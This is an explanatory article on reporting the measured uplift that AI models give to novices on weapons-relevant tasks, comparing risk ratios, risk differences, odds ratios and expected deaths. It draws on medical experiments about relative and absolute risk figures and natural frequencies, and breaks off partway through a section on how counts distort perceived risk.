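# Reporting how much AI helps weapons makers: relative increases, absolute changes and expected deaths

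## What uplift is and the ways to put a number on it

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools they would have used, usually the internet. AI companies and governments try to measure it for tasks relevant to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, because they want to know whether AI enables more people to make such weapons. Suppose that 2 in 100 people finish a laboratory task using the internet alone, and 6 in 100 finish it when they also have an AI model. The AI tripled the success rate, which is an increase of four percentage points. Readers tend to react differently to these two ways of reporting the same result.

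### Uplift and the baseline

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, use the word in the sense above, meaning that novices show uplift if they perform better with large language models (LLMs, the AI behind chatbots) than with internet resources alone. Other organisations use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the US research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to whether bad actors could carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, call the notion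 "not well defined" and say it becomes clear only once researchers specify who the imagined attacker is and what that person needs to achieve.

Even a careful definition of uplift can leave unclear how to calculate it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Amazon for testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, calls uplift a "marginal increase" in one place and a "relative increase" in another. Neither phrase makes clear whether to subtract the two success rates or divide them.

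An uplift trial measures the gap by experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group an AI model, leave the other (the control group) with only the internet, and count how many in each group succeed. The control group's success rate is the baseline. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 153 novices in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Both groups could search the web and watch videos, but only one could use AI models. Search engines now write AI answers, so keeping the baseline free of AI takes some effort. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out.

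A study's design can also weaken the baseline. Gupta and colleagues asked non-experts to write attack plans on paper. They compared people who planned with AI from the start with people who planned without it. They also compared plans that people revised with AI on a second day with the same people's plans from the first day. This second comparison has the weaker baseline because nobody spent a second day revising without AI. Some of any improvement may therefore come from the extra day.

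### Five measures and two invented trials

The arithmetic comes from medicine, where researchers have long compared treated groups with untreated ones. Most of the formulas below appear in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Medical statisticians use "risk" to mean the probability of any event, good or bad, so in an uplift trial the "risk" is the success rate. Below, p₀ is the baseline success rate and p₁ is the success rate with AI.

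Two invented trials have 100 people in each group. In trial A, 2 people succeed without AI and 6 with it. In trial B, which uses an easier task, 30 succeed without AI and 60 with it.

| Measure | Formula | Trial A | Trial B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 3 | 2 |
| Percentage increase | (risk ratio − 1) × 100 | 200% | 100% |
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | +4 percentage points | +30 percentage points |
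| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| One extra success per N people | N = 1 ÷ (p₁ − p₀) | 25 | 3.3 |

A risk ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. A ratio of 3 is a 200% increase, not 300%, because the baseline accounts for the first 100%.

The risk difference is expressed in percentage points. An increase from 2% to 6% is a rise of 4 percentage points, or 200%. Read strictly, "success rose by 4%" would mean an increase from 2% to 2.08%.

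In an example from Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, 10% of untreated people broke a hip over three years, compared with 5% of people who took an osteoporosis drug. The drug cut the risk by 50% in relative terms and by 5 percentage points in absolute terms, and 20 people have to take it for one of them to avoid a fracture. Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* that a fall from 2% to 1% is also a 50% reduction. They also describe a 1995 British warning that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of life-threatening blood clots by 100%, which was an increase from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000.

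Doctors call the last row of the table the number needed to treat, or the number needed to harm when the extra event is a bad one. In trial A, 25 people have to get the AI for one more to succeed than would have without it. According to *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature*, this number depends on the baseline, the time frame and the outcome as well as the treatments. Statins, for instance, cut the risk of heart attacks and similar events by about 20% across a wide range of patients. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, calculate that over ten years this prevents one event per 500 patients who start with a 1% risk, and one per 25 who start with a 20% risk.

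The odds ratio is the AI group's odds divided by the control group's, where odds are successes per failure. In trial B the AI group has 60 successes and 40 failures, so its odds are 1.5. The control group has 30 successes and 70 failures, so its odds are about 0.43, and the odds ratio is 3.5. When success is rare, nearly everyone fails, so dividing by the failures is almost the same as dividing by the whole group, and the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio (3.1 against 3 in trial A). *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* gives a success rate of about 10% as the rough upper limit for this. Above that, the two ratios differ more. Mistaking trial B's odds ratio for a risk ratio would mean thinking that AI multiplied the 30% baseline success rate by 3.5, giving an impossible 105%.

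Mistaking an odds ratio for a risk ratio always exaggerates the effect, and Higgins and colleagues call the error quite common in published medical research. It can happen in uplift studies too, because the usual statistical model for yes-or-no results produces odds ratios. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to 3.4 times.

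### Which trial found more uplift?

Trial A showed more uplift than trial B by the risk ratio, but much less by the risk difference. Trial B also had the higher odds ratio, even though the odds ratio is a relative measure like the risk ratio.

The reason for asking often determines whether to use the ratio or the difference, though no statistical rule does. If 1,000 people like the participants attempted each task, AI would add 40 successes in trial A and 300 in trial B. Someone who wants to know how many more people could do the task needs either the difference or both the ratio and the baseline. From the ratio alone, they can learn only how many times more likely success became.

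Part of the gap between the two ratios is an artefact of how risk ratios work. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a risk ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline. That limit is 50 in trial A and 3.3 in trial B. Even if every participant in trial B had succeeded with AI, the ratio would have been barely higher than trial A's.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or no control participants can finish, because a task that most people can complete with the internet cannot reveal uplift even if it exists. But ratios are least reliable on such tasks. If 4 of 100 people succeed with AI and none of 100 succeed without it, calculating the risk ratio requires dividing by zero. The usual fix, according to Higgins and colleagues, is to add one half to each of the four counts (successes and failures in both groups), which here gives a ratio of 9. If one person in the control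 group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 4, while the risk difference would have fallen only from 4 percentage points to 3.

The risk ratio also depends on which event researchers count. If they count failures instead of successes, trial A goes from 98 to 94, a fall of 4%, and trial B goes from 70 to 40, a fall of 43%. Now the ratio, too, shows the larger effect in B. The same switch only flips the sign of a risk difference and inverts an odds ratio (3.5 becomes 0.29), so the ranking of the trials stays the same under both of those measures. Higgins and colleagues suggest counting the event that marks a change of state and, as a rule of thumb, the rarer one. Everyone in an uplift trial starts out not having done the task, so success is the natural event to count. That choice is still a convention, since "failures fell by 4%" is as true of trial A as "successes tripled".

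### How sure the number is

All these figures are estimates from a limited number of people, and the 95% interval shows how far off they might be. It gives the range of effect sizes that a study's data leave reasonably plausible. (Strictly, if researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.)

Trial A looks much less impressive when its confidence interval is included. By the standard approximate formula, which is rough for counts this small, its risk ratio of 3 has an interval from about 0.6 to 14.5, and its risk difference runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points. The data are consistent with an AI that makes people somewhat worse at the task or one that multiplies their success rate by 14. The tripling reflects a difference of only four people. Trial B's intervals are far tighter, at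 1.4 to 2.8 for the ratio and 17 to 43 points for the difference. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, trial A's ratio would have an interval of roughly 1.8 to 4.9, so the tripling would deserve more attention.

For their main outcome, Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.79 with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the success rate could have fallen to about a quarter of the baseline or more than doubled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report every effect in its original units with a 95% interval, which for a success rate means percentage points.

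### Scale and outcome

The measures so far all compare success at a task. Risk ratios, percentage increases and odds ratios do so in relative terms, and risk differences and "one extra per N" in absolute terms. The choice of what to count is separate from the choice of scale. A study can count people who finish a task, but that number matters because some of them might carry out an attack, which might kill people.

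Gupta and colleagues' experts separately estimate the chance that each step of a plan would succeed, that the whole plan would end with the weapon's release, and that it would cause the mass casualties the scenario calls for (at least 100). All these estimates assume that somebody attempts the plan. An attack probability is the chance that an attack of a stated kind happens in a stated period, so it also has to account for whether anybody tries. Expected deaths are the average of all possible death tolls, including zero, weighted by their probabilities.

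The table below shows each combination of the two choices. The task figures come from trial A. The other figures are invented: a 1% yearly chance of an attack without the AI, a 1.1% chance with it, and 100,000 deaths if an attack happens.

| Scale | Task success | Attack | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative | 200% increase | 10% increase in yearly probability | 10% increase in expected deaths per year |
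| Absolute | +4 percentage points (2% to 6%) | +0.1 percentage points per year (1% to 1.1%) | +100 expected deaths per year (1,000 to 1,100) |

All six cells could describe the same AI model. People discussing how to report uplift usually choose among three of them: the percentage increase in task success, the absolute change in attack probability, and expected deaths. Someone who moves from "200%" to "0.1 percentage points" has changed both the scale and the outcome, and cannot tell which change made the number smaller.

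The step from 200% more task success to a 10% higher chance of attack changes the outcome being measured. The smaller figure depends on the claim that a large gain in the laboratory adds rather little to the chance of an attack, which could be wrong and needs evidence. Going from 10% to 0.1 percentage points changes only the scale, because both figures describe the same risk.

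## Experiments on relative and absolute risk figures

Medical researchers have spent decades testing whether people judge the same change in risk differently when it is given as a relative or an absolute figure. In a typical experiment, some participants read that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 50%, and others read that it cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. The researchers then ask how effective the participants think the drug is, or whether they would take it. People usually view the drug more favourably when they see the relative figure. It is less clear whether they understand relative figures any less well. Few of the experiments test increases in risk, very rare events or readers who make policy, which are the cases closest to AI uplift.

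### Reviews of the medical experiments

In a 2011 Cochrane review of these experiments, Elie Akl and colleagues combined 35 studies of health professionals and members of the public. They assessed separately whether people understood the figure, how large the effect seemed to them, and whether it persuaded them to take or recommend the treatment. Because the studies used different scales, the reviewers converted the results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

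In the table below, positive numbers favour the first format in each row. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative reduction against absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
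| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

The evidence is strongest for persuasion. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means that the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who saw the absolute one. The result held when the reviewers used only high-quality comparisons. The effect on perceived size is less certain because the lower end of its interval is barely above zero.

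The reviewers found almost no difference in how well people understood relative and absolute reductions. The interval is wide enough that either format could be moderately better, but the result gives little support to the idea that relative figures persuade people by confusing them. People understood both formats better than the number needed to treat. Effects also looked larger to people as absolute reductions than as numbers needed to treat, but were no more persuasive, so perceived size can't be the only thing that drives decisions.

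The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because the results varied between studies. None of the comparisons measured what people actually did. They also did not show whether relative figures lead people towards or away from the choice that fits their own values.

Later reviews agree that relative figures are more persuasive. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) drew on 101 studies. They found strong evidence that relative differences influence how effective a treatment seems more than absolute differences do, and moderate to strong evidence that they also have more influence on what people intend to do. They could not tell whether people trust one format more than the other.

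The reviews' findings differ more on understanding. *Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), a review of 91 studies in patients and healthy volunteers, found that people answered more accurately when shown absolute reductions than relative ones. Most of those studies were small, and their methods varied considerably. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), by Benda's team, reviewed evidence on people's ability to recall, compare and calculate differences. It found most of that evidence weak or insufficient because too few studies were comparable.

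*Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (Riera, Latorraca and colleagues, 2023) lists presenting absolute rather than relative risk among the approaches that seem to help. But its 80 sources include the Cochrane review, so it doesn't independently support that review.

### Patients, the public and doctors

A more persuasive figure isn't necessarily misleading. The absolute figure may be the one that misleads people, by making a worthwhile benefit look trivial. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports an online trial designed with this problem in mind. The 2,978 participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins. Before seeing any figures on the benefit, they rated how much they would mind getting heart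 disease, paying $50 a month and taking a pill every day.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of six descriptions of the same benefit, a 30% cut in a ten-year risk of 6%. One description gave the relative reduction, and the other five gave absolute figures: the risk difference, the number needed to treat, the two event rates, the number of tablets needed, and natural frequencies (counts out of one group of people). Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose statins, compared with between 51% and 56% in each of the other five groups.

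In every group, people who cared more about heart disease than about the cost and the pills were more likely to choose the drug. Seeing the relative figure raised the share choosing it by about 20 percentage points, both among people whose values leaned against statins (66% versus 46%) and among those whose values leaned towards them (84% versus 63%). It seems to have shifted everyone by a similar amount, and their choices were still linked to their values. The trial can't show which group chose better, because nobody knows what share of these people ought to take statins.

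Carling and colleagues reported the difference as an odds ratio of 2.4. Based on the percentages, people who saw the relative figure were about 1.4 times as likely to choose statins.

People also tend to like the relative format. *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects on Patient Choice Be Evaluated?* (Carling and colleagues, 2008) reports a pilot with 770 people, who saw all six versions at the end; 51% preferred the relative reduction. In the main trial, 30% preferred the relative reduction, 31% preferred natural frequencies and 5% preferred the plain risk difference. Asking readers which format they prefer is therefore a poor way to find one that won't sway them.

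Doctors respond to these figures much as patients do. In a 2011 trial, Perneger and Agoritsas described a new drug that lowered mortality but had more side effects than existing drugs, and asked both groups whether it was effective. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues report in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (2026) that 94% of doctors and 90% of patients agreed it was when the description gave a relative fall in mortality. When it gave the same change as a fall of two percentage points, 68% of doctors and 67% of patients agreed. Perneger and Agoritsas had expected doctors to be more sophisticated, according to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011).

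The same trial separates the effect of the scale from the effect of counting survivors instead of deaths. Some doctors saw the two-point change as a rise in survival instead of a fall in mortality, and only 52% of them called the drug effective. That share had dropped by 26 points when the figures changed from relative to absolute mortality, and it dropped by another 16 when they changed from deaths to survivors.

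Some of the most striking results in this field come from switching from relative to absolute figures and from the risk of dying to the chance of avoiding death at the same time. In one example from *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, 68% of general practitioners would take a drug that halved their risk of dying from heart disease within ten years, but only 18% would take one that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The two drugs have the same effect, since a fall in risk from 2% to 1% is a halving. Because the wording also changed from dying to avoiding death, the 50-point gap overstates the effect of switching from relative to absolute figures.

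### When the risk goes up

Nearly all of this evidence concerns treatments that lower a risk. Uplift is an increase in risk, and people may react differently to a rise than to a fall of the same size.

*Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports a telephone survey of 952 adults in Michigan that directly tested how people respond to an increase in risk. Interviewers asked people to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease, and a daily medicine that would greatly reduce her chances of getting it. About 67% would recommend that she take it. Interviewers then told some people about a side effect, saying either that the medicine would double her risk of breast cancer or that it would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. They told others about a further benefit, a lower risk of heart disease,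 also in one of two formats. Later in the interview, people heard about the effect they had not yet been told about.

This table gives the percentage who would recommend the medicine after each combination.

| Breast cancer risk | Nothing about heart disease | Heart disease risk falls by more than half | Heart disease risk falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about breast cancer | 66.8% | 73.3% | 71.6% |
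| Doubles | 21.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| Rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 49.0% | 62.8% | 42.9% |

Support for the medicine fell by 46 percentage points when people were told that it doubled the risk of cancer, and by 18 when they were told the same risk in absolute terms. When people heard only about the medicine's benefit for heart disease, the format made almost no difference to support (73% against 72%). So the effect of a relative figure seems to depend heavily on what it describes. Hembroff and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the risk of cancer and so imagine a large risk doubling, while the heart disease figures were close to what people already assumed.

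The researchers also conclude that people given absolute figures make remarkably rational decisions, but their table only partly supports this. Among 10,000 women like the friend, the medicine would cause one extra case of breast cancer, prevent 30 cases of heart disease and also protect against the bone disease. Yet only 43% of the people who heard both effects in absolute terms would recommend it. Support was 20 percentage points higher among those who heard the cancer risk in absolute terms and the heart benefit as "more than half". One possible reason is that "1 in 200" and "1 in 500" are hard to compare. Benda's team found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates with a common base, such as 50 and 20 per 10,000.

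This is one survey, from 1997, about advice to an imaginary friend. It does show that a relative figure can make a small added danger look much larger, as it can a small benefit.

The 1995 British warning about newer contraceptive pills, which also described the doubling of a very small risk, has become a standard example of the harm that relative figures can do. It is weaker evidence about formats than the Michigan survey because no comparable group of women received the same warning in absolute numbers. Even a clear rise in unplanned pregnancies afterwards would therefore not show how much of the reaction came from the doubling, the official source or the mention of life-threatening clots.

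### What readers do about the baseline

Because a ratio leaves out the baseline, readers have to fill the gap with a guess, unless they overlook that there is a gap.

Farmer and colleagues measured the guesses in an experiment on the BBC News website. In March 2019 the site ran a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a modest decline in memory and thinking. In one version, eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the chance of the condition by 50%. In the other, about 9 in 100 people who ate that much had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 who ate less than one portion. A link at the end led to a survey, which 1,093 eligible readers completed.

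The researchers asked 189 readers of the "50%" version to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were close to the true values of 19 and 9, but 97% of the readers were wrong, and the median error on the higher risk was 11 in 100. Readers of the other version, which gave the absolute risks, only had to remember them, and their median error was zero. Theirs was an easier task, but making the task easier is the practical reason to print the numbers. Both groups found the story equally interesting, and the absolute figures did not make it seem harder to follow.

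Farmer and colleagues point out that the group average was probably accurate because individual errors cancelled out. They warn that this might not happen for much rarer or more obscure risks, such as a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Errors also wouldn't cancel out if most readers shared the same misconception, as the Michigan respondents may have about breast cancer.

Several experiments suggest that stating the baseline next to the ratio helps less than one might hope. Farmer and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Malenka and colleagues in which patients received both the baseline and the relative change, but only 28% correctly identified the absolute benefit.

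Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, told all 101 dentists in their trial that 4 in 100 patients with a gum disease would lose several teeth without treatment. One group read that treatment reduced this risk by 25%, or by 50% if the dentist added antibiotics. The other group read that 3 in 100 would lose several teeth after treatment, or 2 in 100 with antibiotics. The researchers then asked how many patients in 100 would avoid losing teeth because of the treatment. The correct answers were one without antibiotics and two with them.

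Only 25% of the dentists in the relative group and 31% in the absolute group got both answers right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the relative group, the most common answers were 25 and 50, because many dentists applied the percentage to all patients instead of to the four at risk. In the absolute group, 97 and 98 were among the most common answers. Those dentists credited the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them anyway. Overestimates of 20 patients or more were more common in the relative group (69%) than in the absolute group (45%).

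Readers of uplift trials can make a mistake much like the second one. If 6 in 100 people finish a task with AI, a reader may credit the AI with all 6, although 2 would have finished with the internet alone.

This trial also goes against the usual pattern. The dentists who saw absolute numbers rated the treatment as more effective than the other dentists did, and the two groups were about equally willing to recommend antibiotics. Believing that treatment saves 97 patients in 100 would explain a high rating. Readers can therefore overestimate an effect from absolute numbers too, if they misunderstand what the numbers count.

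*Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* (Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people notice the size of a relative figure. Interviewers offered 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over an imaginary drug that reduced the risk of a heart attack by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%, chosen at random. About half also heard the baseline risk, that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years.

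Acceptance was 49% for the 10% reduction and between 58% and 60% for all the larger ones, so a sixfold difference in benefit raised acceptance by about 10 percentage points. Stating the baseline made no significant difference to overall acceptance, which was 57% with it and 58% without. Among people who heard the baseline, acceptance rose from 50% to 64% as the reduction grew, but the researchers could not confirm that the baseline had made people more sensitive to the figure. Three-quarters of all participants said that the size of the effect was not difficult to understand, and hearing the baseline didn't change that share.

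The baseline may have made little difference because participants who weren't told it still knew that their risk was "slightly increased", which is perhaps how most people would think of 1%. Some may also have mistaken the percentages for absolute reductions. Still, the result fits poorly with the simple idea that bigger relative numbers cause more alarm or enthusiasm. If it carries over to risk increases, many readers would react to "doubled" and "tripled" in much the same way.

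How a writer states the baseline may matter more than whether they include it. "The risk was 2% and it tripled" leaves readers to calculate the new risk, while "the risk rose from 2% to 6%" gives it to them. The BBC's absolute version also did the calculation for its readers. A writer can instead give the baseline first and then only the increase, as in "2 in 100, plus 4 more". According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, this approach lowered people's perception of the risk.

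### Officials and rare, deliberate events

Cochrane's reviewers counted none of their 35 studies as a study of policymakers. The closest evidence is a postal questionnaire in which Fahey and colleagues (1995) asked 182 members of 13 health authorities and similar bodies in the English region of Anglia and Oxford how willing they would be to fund breast cancer screening and rehabilitation after heart trouble. The questionnaire presented the same research results as a relative reduction in risk, an absolute reduction, the proportion of patients who stayed free of the event, and the number needed to treat. Members were significantly more willing to fund either programme when they saw the relative reduction.

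These people were judging how to spend public money, so the effect isn't confined to patients choosing for themselves. But filling in a questionnaire differs from making a funding decision, in which members would discuss the evidence with colleagues and have to give up funding something else.

The gap between formats was wider for breast screening, where the outcome is rarer. This is expected, because the same relative reduction is a smaller absolute reduction when the baseline is lower. For an event as rare as a mass-casualty biological attack, the relative and absolute figures would be very far apart, and whether readers are alarmed or indifferent could depend heavily on which one a report uses.

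None of the experiments described here tested security officials or concerned AI. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) came closer, with an experiment on 1,202 people that dealt with organisations that pass on experts' uncertain judgements. Readers understood the intended probabilities better from numbers, or from words and numbers together, than from words alone. Because the experiment compared words with numbers, it can't show how officials would react to a ratio as opposed to a difference.

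Some of the medical findings probably apply to security officials too. Professional training did not protect doctors from the effect in the 2011 trial, and Carling and colleagues found that adjusting for people's skill with numbers barely changed the results. Officials may have more time than the participants had, and analysts who can answer their questions, but whether these would help is a guess.

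Giving both figures works less well for weapons than for medicine. A medical researcher can count how many untreated patients have heart attacks, but there may be few or no past attacks with a particular weapon, and the chance of one depends on what attackers choose to do and how governments respond. An official who asks for the baseline may get an expert's estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten. The absolute change would then be wrong by the same factor, even if the ratio were exactly right. Giving both figures still helps, because the reader can see which number is the guess.

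A relative figure can be less alarming than an absolute one, and sometimes fairer. Farmer and colleagues give the example of unemployment, where a rise of 18,000 people may sound more dramatic than a rise of 0.1%. Similarly, 100 more expected deaths a year could alarm readers more than a 10% increase. Farmer and colleagues also allow that a relative figure may be appropriate when a risk is small, its consequences are severe and avoiding it is easy, as with wearing a seat belt. Some officials might see a cheap safeguard against a biological attack the same way.

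In the medical experiments, both groups also read about the same heart attacks or deaths, and only the scale changes. Readers would very likely find a 200% rise in task success more worrying than a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of an attack. But those figures measure different outcomes as well as using different scales, so the experiments can't show how much of that reaction would be a mistake.

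## Natural frequencies and very small probabilities

Advice on explaining risk often favours counts of people over percentages. Much of that advice goes back to *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. They tested counts with a nested structure, which a plain "5 in 100" lacks, and most of the benefit seems to depend on that structure.

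### One screening test, worked twice

Their main example is breast screening. Among 40-year-old women who attend, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer?

With percentages, the answer requires Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Multiplying 1% by 80% gives the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, 0.8%. Multiplying 99% by 9.6% gives the share who test positive without having cancer, about 9.5%. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is then

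0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9.5) ≈ 7.8%.

Most people find this very hard. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report that 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%.

The same problem is much shorter when stated in counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

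The multiplication is no longer needed because the counts already include the baseline. The 8 is small because only 10 of the 1,000 women had cancer, whereas the 80% would be the same however common cancer was. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare this to how a doctor would learn from experience in a society without writing. If she has seen 1,000 patients, she only needs to remember how many had both the symptom and the disease, and how many had the symptom without the disease.

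Counts that divide up a single starting group in this way are natural frequencies. (The 1995 paper calls them "frequency formats".)

### Why "5 in 100" is something else

"5 in 100" is only another way to write 5%. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* calls it a simple frequency and distinguishes it from a natural frequency, but many writers don't make this distinction. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* (2005) gives "a one in five chance" as an example of a natural frequency, and *How general is the natural frequency effect* (2024) applies the term to any pair of whole numbers in the form "a out of b".

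The loose usage matters because the evidence for nested counts does not apply to simple ones. The guide for decision aids allows either percentages or simple frequencies for the chance of a single event. For comparing two independent chances, it mildly favours percentages, since each is one number instead of two.

Counts can also describe separate groups instead of parts of one population. "800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 women without it" doesn't show how common the disease is, so the reader still has to multiply to account for the 1% of women who have cancer.

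An uplift trial gives two simple frequencies from separate groups, such as 6 in 100 people and 2 in 100. Natural frequencies become useful when one chance depends on another, as when someone must attempt an attack before it can succeed.

### How much nested counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems like the screening one to 60 students in Salzburg. They scored an answer as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in natural frequencies. In a shorter version, which gave only the two numbers needed for the final division, they solved 28% with percentages and 50% with natural frequencies.

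Later results were less impressive on average. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 papers in a 2017 meta-analysis. According to Weber, Binder and Krauss's *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (2018), it found that 4% of people answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. That is a sixfold improvement, or 20 percentage points, but about three-quarters of people still got the wrong answer. Success with natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90% across the comparisons. An earlier conference summary of the project, McDowell and Jacobs's *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016), reports that the advantage was smaller when both versions of a problem came with a diagram.

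To find out why so many people still fail, Weber and colleagues asked 180 students in Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, to show their working. When the problem was given in counts, students converted them into probabilities in 49% of cases. Only 9% of those solutions were correct, compared with 61% when students kept the counts. Some students given probabilities turned them into counts, and 53% of their solutions were correct.

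Weber and colleagues blame habit, because German schools teach probability mostly with fractions and percentages. The students chose their own method, so those who used counts might have been better at mathematics, but this is less likely because the strongest group used counts no more often than the others (32% of solutions against 35%).

In a study of 342 college students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

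Natural frequencies also help professionals. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians reached the right answer 46% of the time with frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) describes a study in which 21% of 160 gynaecologists interpreted a positive mammogram correctly from probabilities, and 87% did so after learning to translate them into natural frequencies. The 87% reflects the training as well as the format, so we shouldn't expect readers to do nearly as well when a report only prints nested counts.

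Scoring can inflate the measured benefit of natural frequencies. Pighin and colleagues (2016) argue that one reported success came from overly generous scoring. An answer of "12 out of 10,000" would have counted as correct even from people who divided the number of correct positive results by the number of people tested, instead of by the number who tested positive.

### Counting or nesting?

Researchers agree that natural frequencies help but disagree about why. An evolutionary explanation is that human minds may handle frequencies better than probabilities because people have always learned about risks by meeting cases one after another, while percentages became common only in the 19th century. Cosmides and Tooby, who favour this view, reworded a well-known disease problem in counts, and 72% of people solved it. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015) compares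 this with 18% for the original wording. However, some people could have reached the right answer by a wrong method, because the correct answer is 1 in 51, or about 2%, and wrongly dividing 1 by 50 also gives 2%.

The rival explanation, nested-sets theory, is that people do better once they can see which group is part of which. In the screening example, they need to see that the 8 women with cancer are among the 103 who tested positive. On this view, a good diagram could help as much as counts do.

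Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's own results give some support for the idea that structure matters. In a second experiment, with 15 students, they replaced "the probability is 80% that she will test positive" with "80% of women with breast cancer will test positive". Students solved about 12% of problems with the first wording and 11% with the second, so mentioning a whole population is not enough to help. In the Salzburg experiment, removing some of the arithmetic raised success from 16% to 28% without using any counts.

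But structure may not explain everything. The shorter versions of the Salzburg problems gave the same two quantities in both formats, and students did much better with counts than with percentages (50% against 28%). Perhaps 8 out of 103 is easier to work with than 0.8% and 10.3%.

A statement about one person can also keep the nesting: "She has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and in 8 of those 10 she would test positive." Both camps expect this wording to help, because the calculation is the same. The wording is convenient for events that don't belong to a population of similar cases.

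### How counts distort the size of a risk

A format can make the arithmetic easier and still give a misleading impression of how big a risk is. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) reports a survey of 2,500 people in the UK that measured how big different risks seemed to them. Participants imagined receiving an estimate of their risk of dying if they caught the virus. They rated each of five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", scored from 0 to 100.

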